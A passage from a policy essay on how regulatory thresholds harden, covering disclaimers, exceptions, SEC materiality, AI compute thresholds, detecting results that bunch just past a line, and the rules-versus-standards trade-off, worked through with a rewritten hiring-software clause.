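These are insiders' recollections, so they do not show how much difference a disclaimer makes. *Policies that Bind?*, which draws on a survey about 41 FDA policies, 21 of them made through guidance, concludes that the subject needs more quantitative research. Disclaimers still seem worth including because they take almost no effort to add and give a company's lawyer something to cite.

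Where a caveat appears may matter more than how strongly it is worded. The agencies behind the four-fifths rule published their clearest warning in 1979, in a separate document from the ratio, and most people who copied the ratio omitted the warning. A caveat is harder to omit when it is in the same sentence as the number, as in "investigators will look further if the ratio is below 0.8".

### A right to use another method

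An agency can back up the disclaimer with a procedure for departing from the guidance. Under the FDA's regulation, a company may take another approach that complies with the law, and the agency offers to discuss the plan in advance. A reviewer who wants to depart from guidance needs a good reason and a supervisor's agreement. If a reviewer treats guidance as binding, the company can complain to the reviewer's supervisor, then to the next supervisor up, and eventually to an ombudsman.

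The Administrative Conference of the United States gave all agencies similar advice in Recommendation 2017-5, which grew out of Parrillo's study. According to the Conference's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2019), it advised agencies to let people propose alternatives to a policy statement, and not to treat failure to follow one as an independent reason to act against anyone. In 2019 the Conference extended most of this advice to interpretive rules. An agency may still order junior staff to follow the guidance, provided that somebody more senior can grant exceptions and the public knows whom to ask. The Conference also warned that a right of appeal may not be a fair opportunity if appealing costs too much.

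Cost often discourages companies from using alternatives that guidance allows. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes circulars that describe one acceptable way to comply with a rule. An airline can propose a different way, but a trade association official told Parrillo that the airline would in effect have to redo the agency's research and testing for its own method. So the method in the circular becomes, in practice, the required one. If an airline does pay for the tests and the FAA then allows everyone to use the new method, its competitors get it without paying for them.

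Exceptions also create work and risk for officials, who can't take a company's word that its method is safe and who expect blame if it isn't. A former senior FDA lawyer thought the office for new drugs was more flexible than the one for generic drugs, partly because the generic office had to approve about ten times as many applications, though not every interviewee agreed. The Army Corps of Engineers decides about 45,000 times a year whether the Clean Water Act covers a piece of land, and it reduced its guidance to a form so that field staff could apply it. When the Obama administration issued draft guidance that took a different approach, staff kept following the old form, according to an official at an environmental group.

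Companies also hesitate to use the complaint procedure. One former senior FDA official urged them to report unfair treatment but received only a couple of complaints a year. Firms worry about annoying a reviewer they will meet again. Two industry executives told Parrillo that deliberate retaliation was rarer than people believed, but that an overruled official might unconsciously be less helpful next time. Companies usually get around this by having a trade association raise the problem without naming them. Supervisors are also reluctant to overrule reviewers, because they have to keep working with them. Agencies can instead send appeals to an official outside the reviewer's chain of command.

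Parrillo's preferred remedy is "principled flexibility", in which an agency publishes its reason for each exception and gives the same treatment to anyone in the same position later. The FAA does something like this for new aircraft technology. It negotiates exceptions privately to protect trade secrets, then publishes a general policy once the technology has matured. Parrillo and Otis recommend that every agency adopt the cheap measures, such as disclaimers and ensuring that senior officials can grant exceptions. They accept that agencies will have to ration the expensive ones, including published reasons and staff training. Parrillo would spend the money first on the guidance that companies feel most pressure to follow, which would make bank examiners' AI guidance a high priority.

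### A reason printed beside the number

A figure is easier to update if the drafter explains where it came from. President Biden's 2023 order gave no reason for 10^26. If the drafters had written that the figure was about five times the compute used for the largest model of the day, a legislator borrowing it in 2025 would have known to check the compute of the largest model at that time. Using the estimate for Grok-3, the same calculation gives 2.3 × 10^27, or 23 times the figure California adopted. The legislator might still have preferred 10^26, but would have had to justify it.

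The European Commission's quick revision of its draft figure for general-purpose models is a small piece of evidence that explaining a figure makes it easier to revise. The draft explained the figure with examples, so officials had a reason to raise it once they decided the examples were unrepresentative.

Giving the honest reason for a threshold can be embarrassing. To explain why it chose 80% for hiring in 1971, the Californian panel would have had to write that some members wanted 90% and others 70%. Employers might then have taken the figure less seriously, which is roughly what the agencies asked for in 1979.

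### A number that starts an inquiry

Accounting offers a well-documented attempt to turn a fixed threshold back into a starting point. American companies don't have to correct errors in their accounts that are immaterial, meaning they wouldn't matter to a reasonable investor. Many accountants came to assume that an error below 5% was immaterial unless something egregious was going on, such as theft by senior managers. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), issued by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, accepted the 5% threshold as a first step but said that relying on it alone had no basis in law or in the accounting literature.

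The staff let accountants keep 5% for a preliminary assumption but called it "only the beginning of an analysis" and listed circumstances that could make a smaller error material. Suppose a company earned $100 million but reported $104 million, and analysts had expected $103 million. The error is only 4%, but it hides that the company missed expectations.

Two decades later, *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson, 2019) examined 108 cases in which the SEC had asked a company to explain how it had judged an error's materiality. Nine in ten explanations discussed at least one of the circumstances on the SEC's list, and about half discussed all nine. The bulletin seems to have changed what companies write. But the paper also cites research showing that six of the eight largest audit firms still expected, suggested or required in their manuals the use of 5% of pre-tax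 income as the basis for judging materiality.

SEC staff wrote the list mainly to catch small errors that mattered, but managers mostly used context to excuse large ones. In half of the explanations, the error had misstated at least one period's earnings by 23.7% or more. Managers often argued that earnings in that period were unusually low, which makes any error look large in percentage terms. Acito and colleagues found 17–26% of these arguments suspect, but the SEC challenged none of them. It challenged about 16% of the explanations for any reason.

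The sample leans toward difficult cases, because the SEC mostly asks about errors that aren't obviously trivial. It still shows a weakness of open-ended inquiries, in which the company writes the analysis and somebody else has to find time to dispute it. An expert quoted in Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) said that companies might be misapplying the guidance or using context opportunistically, and that she could not tell which from her research.

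Auditors' own thresholds also vary. *Auditors’ Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, which uses figures that audit firms gave their regulator, found that auditors do not simply apply 5%. Those who chose looser thresholds tended to work fewer hours and propose smaller corrections, and in extreme cases their clients had to restate their accounts more often. The study cannot show that the loose thresholds caused the restatements, but it gives regulators a reason to ask auditors how they chose their thresholds.

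### Second measures and presumptions

A second measure helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two tests misses 20% of biased hiring tools and wrongly flags 10% of fair ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If failing either test starts an inquiry, only 4% of biased tools go undetected, but investigators also have to look at 19% of fair ones. If a tool has to fail both tests, only 1% of fair tools are flagged, but 36% of biased tools go undetected. Whether a tool must fail one test or both can therefore matter more than the exact thresholds.

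These figures assume that vendors are not tuning their tools to pass both tests. The agency also has to choose the measures itself, because a company that can choose among benchmarks has more chances to find a flattering one. The managers in Acito's study typically compared an error with several benchmarks, such as earnings, total assets and the affected line of the accounts, whereas earlier research found that auditors of public companies generally use one.

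A rebuttable presumption puts more pressure on the firm than an inquiry does, because the firm has to prove that the usual conclusion is wrong. That suits cases where the firm holds the evidence. For example, an employer can find out whether its hiring test predicts performance much more easily than an investigator can. How flexible a presumption is in practice depends on the office that hears the rebuttals. The EU's 10^25 presumption is rebuttable, but a provider's extra duties continue while the Commission considers its evidence, so until the Commission decides, the effect is the same as a refusal.

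### Dates and outside reviewers

Many agencies promise to keep guidance up to date without saying when. The FDA's regulation commits it to review its guidance "periodically". The European Commission can update its compute threshold but has no deadline for doing so. California requires a yearly review but gives the reviewers no power to act on it. A stronger clause would set a date, grant the power to act, and specify a default that takes effect if nobody acts.

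The usual default is that the text expires. This forces someone to decide whether to renew it, though they may not decide carefully. In June 2026, White House staff renewed the paperwork approval for the 1978 hiring guidelines unchanged, two weeks after the Justice Department had called the guidelines unconstitutional. A drafter can make routine renewal harder by requiring the agency to publish new evidence for the figure.

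Letting guidance expire can also backfire, because the caveats disappear while any numbers that have spread into contracts and software remain in use. A threshold that changes automatically avoids this. For example, a compute figure could double each year unless the agency voted to hold it. But the drafter has to guess the right rate of change, and companies that planned around the old figure will want notice. The Administrative Conference advises agencies to give due regard to reasonable reliance of this kind when they modify an interpretive rule.

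Outside reviewers have done some of the most useful work on the tests in these cases. The Government Accountability Office's 2017 decision weakened the guidance on corporate loans, and New York State's Comptroller criticised New York City's enforcement of its hiring-audit law. Neither reviewer had written the text under review, whereas officials who write guidance can become attached to it. Two of Parrillo's interviewees, one discussing the FDA and the other the agency that runs Medicare, mentioned the staff's "sense of ownership" of guidance they had helped to draft.

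Congress can also order an agency to review its own guidance practices. A 2023 statute led the FDA to reassess its practices and publish a draft report and plan. Publication lets outsiders criticise the review, but an agency assessing its own work will probably be lenient.

### Looking for results just past the line

If firms adjust their results to meet a threshold, the results will often cluster just on the safe side of it. Suppose employers report 50 impact ratios between 0.78 and 0.82, with 12 below 0.80 and 38 above. Without adjustment, the two halves of such a narrow range should hold similar numbers. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

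The check cannot show why the results bunch. Vendors may have tuned their models, employers may have withheld bad audits, or a few firms may have improved their hiring until they passed and then stopped. The check also needs results from both sides of the line, which a regulator may not have if only firms above it must report.

SEC staff went further and treated bunching as evidence. They wrote that investors would generally consider it significant if managers misstated earnings by an amount just under a percentage threshold in order to manage their results. Deliberately aiming for 4.9% may therefore be significant evidence that an error is material, though it does not make the error material. The rule works well against people whose intent can be proved, usually through their emails, but it can't do much about software that finds the threshold during training.

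### The case for a hard line

All of these devices make a text longer and its effect harder to predict, which is a serious argument for using a plain number and accepting the mistakes it causes.

Colin Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) compares three ways to decide when airline pilots must stop flying. An agency could ground everyone at 60, ground anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", or publish tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors. Diver judges a rule by whether everyone understands its words the same way (transparency), whether people can apply it without much effort (accessibility), and whether it produces the results the drafter wants (congruence). The age limit is clear and easy to apply but grounds many safe pilots. People will disagree about what "unreasonable" means. The tables may sort pilots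 accurately, but they are hard to use.

Adding exceptions does not remove the problem. If the agency lets healthy 60-year-olds keep flying, it has to define "healthy". "Reasonably healthy" is vague, and a requirement to run five miles in 40 minutes is precise but has little to do with flying. Diver also points out that handling requests for exceptions can use up much of what the agency saved with a simple rule.

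His framework gives some idea of when a hard line is worth the errors it causes. Clear rules work best when violations are easy to hide, when officials decide a huge number of cases, or when a large enforcement staff is spread over many places. Flexible rules work better when each mistake does a lot of harm. By this reasoning, a fixed number makes more sense for hiring software, which thousands of employers use, than for the most powerful AI models, which come from a handful of companies that an agency could examine one at a time.

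Diver also distinguishes rules for the public from rules for an agency's own staff, who need less precise wording because they have training and supervisors. The four-fifths rule was meant to help investigators choose cases, but employers could also read it and wanted to know how to avoid investigation.

Louis Kaplow argues in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that precise rules usually cost more to write, while vague standards cost more to interpret and apply. Suppose an agency spends $2 million on research to settle on a figure, and each firm then spends $5,000 checking its compliance. With a vague standard, the agency spends only $200,000, but each firm needs $50,000 of legal advice. The rule is cheaper overall if it applies to more than 40 firms. For 1,000 firms, the rule costs $7 million and the standard more than $50 million. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what a rule intends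 if they can find out cheaply what it means.

Small firms have the most to lose from vague guidance, because $50,000 of advice is a large expense for a company with ten employees. Larger firms dislike vague guidance too. Coleen Klasmeier, a lawyer who advises drug companies, told Parrillo that it is hard to get a business to comply without "something specific to point to", like a 65-mile-per-hour speed limit.

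Hard lines also make it easier to treat everyone alike. Andrew DeLaski, who runs a group campaigning for energy-efficient appliances, told Parrillo that he expects the Energy Department to stick to its guidance because one-off departures look like special treatment. He recalled refrigerator makers who "cried bloody murder" when they found a competitor running a required energy test less strictly than they did. Publishing reasons for each exception would help, but companies with lawyers in Washington would still read them first. Even the Administrative Conference of the United States, which recommends flexible guidance, has generally favoured precise rules.

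Flexible guidance can also let an agency avoid public comment. After the FDA adopted a rule on drug labels in 2006, it quickly issued about 20 guidance documents that, according to Klasmeier, everybody knew companies would have to follow. Many people saw this as an "end run" around the rule. The FDA normally invites comments on drafts of its more important guidance, which reduces the problem, but many agencies don't take comments on theirs.

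These are good reasons for hard lines that an agency adopts openly, as a legislative rule, with evidence and public comment. They are weaker reasons for keeping a rough figure that hardened by accident, because nobody did the $2 million of research that makes Kaplow's precise rule worth having. An agency that knows thousands of firms will need a number should probably do that research at the start.

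### One clause rewritten

Consider a one-line piece of guidance on hiring software: "A ratio below 0.8 is evidence of bias." With all of the devices above, it might read:

> This paragraph is non-binding guidance. We will look more closely at a hiring tool if one group's selection rate is below 0.8 of the highest group's, or if the gap exceeds two standard errors. We chose 0.8 to keep our caseload manageable, and meeting it does not show that a tool is fair. We will presume that a flagged tool needs changing unless the employer shows that its scores predict job performance equally well for each group. Employers may propose another test, and we will publish our answer, with reasons, within 60 days. Each year our Inspector General will publish a review of these figures, including whether results cluster just above 0.8. This paragraph lapses on January 1, 2030 unless we reissue it with current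 evidence.

A compliance officer would start by putting two numbers, 0.8 and 2.0, into a dashboard that shows a green light if the tool passes both tests. The other sentences in the guidance don't fit on a dashboard. The sentence about caseload would encourage her, since it means a tool that passes both tests is less likely to attract an investigator.

She would then notice that the paragraph does not specify which applicants to count together. Suppose her tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women. The ratio of the two rates is 0.80, which passes, but the gap is about 4.5 standard errors, which fails. If she reports ten job categories separately, each with 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advancing, the gap in each is only 1.4 standard errors, so all ten reports pass even though the outcomes for applicants are the same.

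The Inspector General would see ten ratios of 0.80 and might become suspicious. An employer could avoid this by testing the tool on several sets of past applicants and reporting only the one that gives 0.84. The agency could close both gaps by requiring employers to combine all applicants from the past 12 months and to disclose every test they ran. That would add about 20 more words, along with a disclosure duty that guidance cannot impose.

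She would almost certainly not propose another test, because that would draw the agency's attention to her tool and her competitors could use whatever test the agency approved. She also would not rely on the 60-day promise, because the paragraph is not binding on anyone, including the agency. If she wanted an exception, she would ask her trade association to raise it.

The presumption would worry her more. To rebut it, she needs evidence that the tool predicts performance equally well for each group, but she has no performance records for the people her company rejected. She would ask a consultant how close the predictions have to be to count as "equally well", and the consultant would give her a number. If other consultants gave the same number, it would begin to harden into a third threshold that the agency had not chosen.

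Her lawyer, though, would object that the same sentence is too binding. "We will presume" sounds like a decision already made, and if investigators applied it without exceptions, a judge might find that the agency had issued a legislative rule without public comment. The agency could change "will" to "may", but employers would then know less about what to expect.

She expects the agency to renew the paragraph in 2030 with a few new citations. If it lapsed instead, she would leave the dashboard unchanged, because her customers' contracts would still mention 0.8.

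The rewritten clause is still better than the original, under which she could stop once the ratio reached 0.80. Now a large company with a wide gap in selection rates has to split its data, hide some test results or find out whether its tool works, and it can safely explain only the last of these to an investigator. The rewritten clause helps a small employer with 20 applicants much less, because its ratio may fall below 0.80 by chance and it probably cannot afford the study that would rebut the presumption. The agency could exempt employers with few applicants, but it would need to choose a cutoff.
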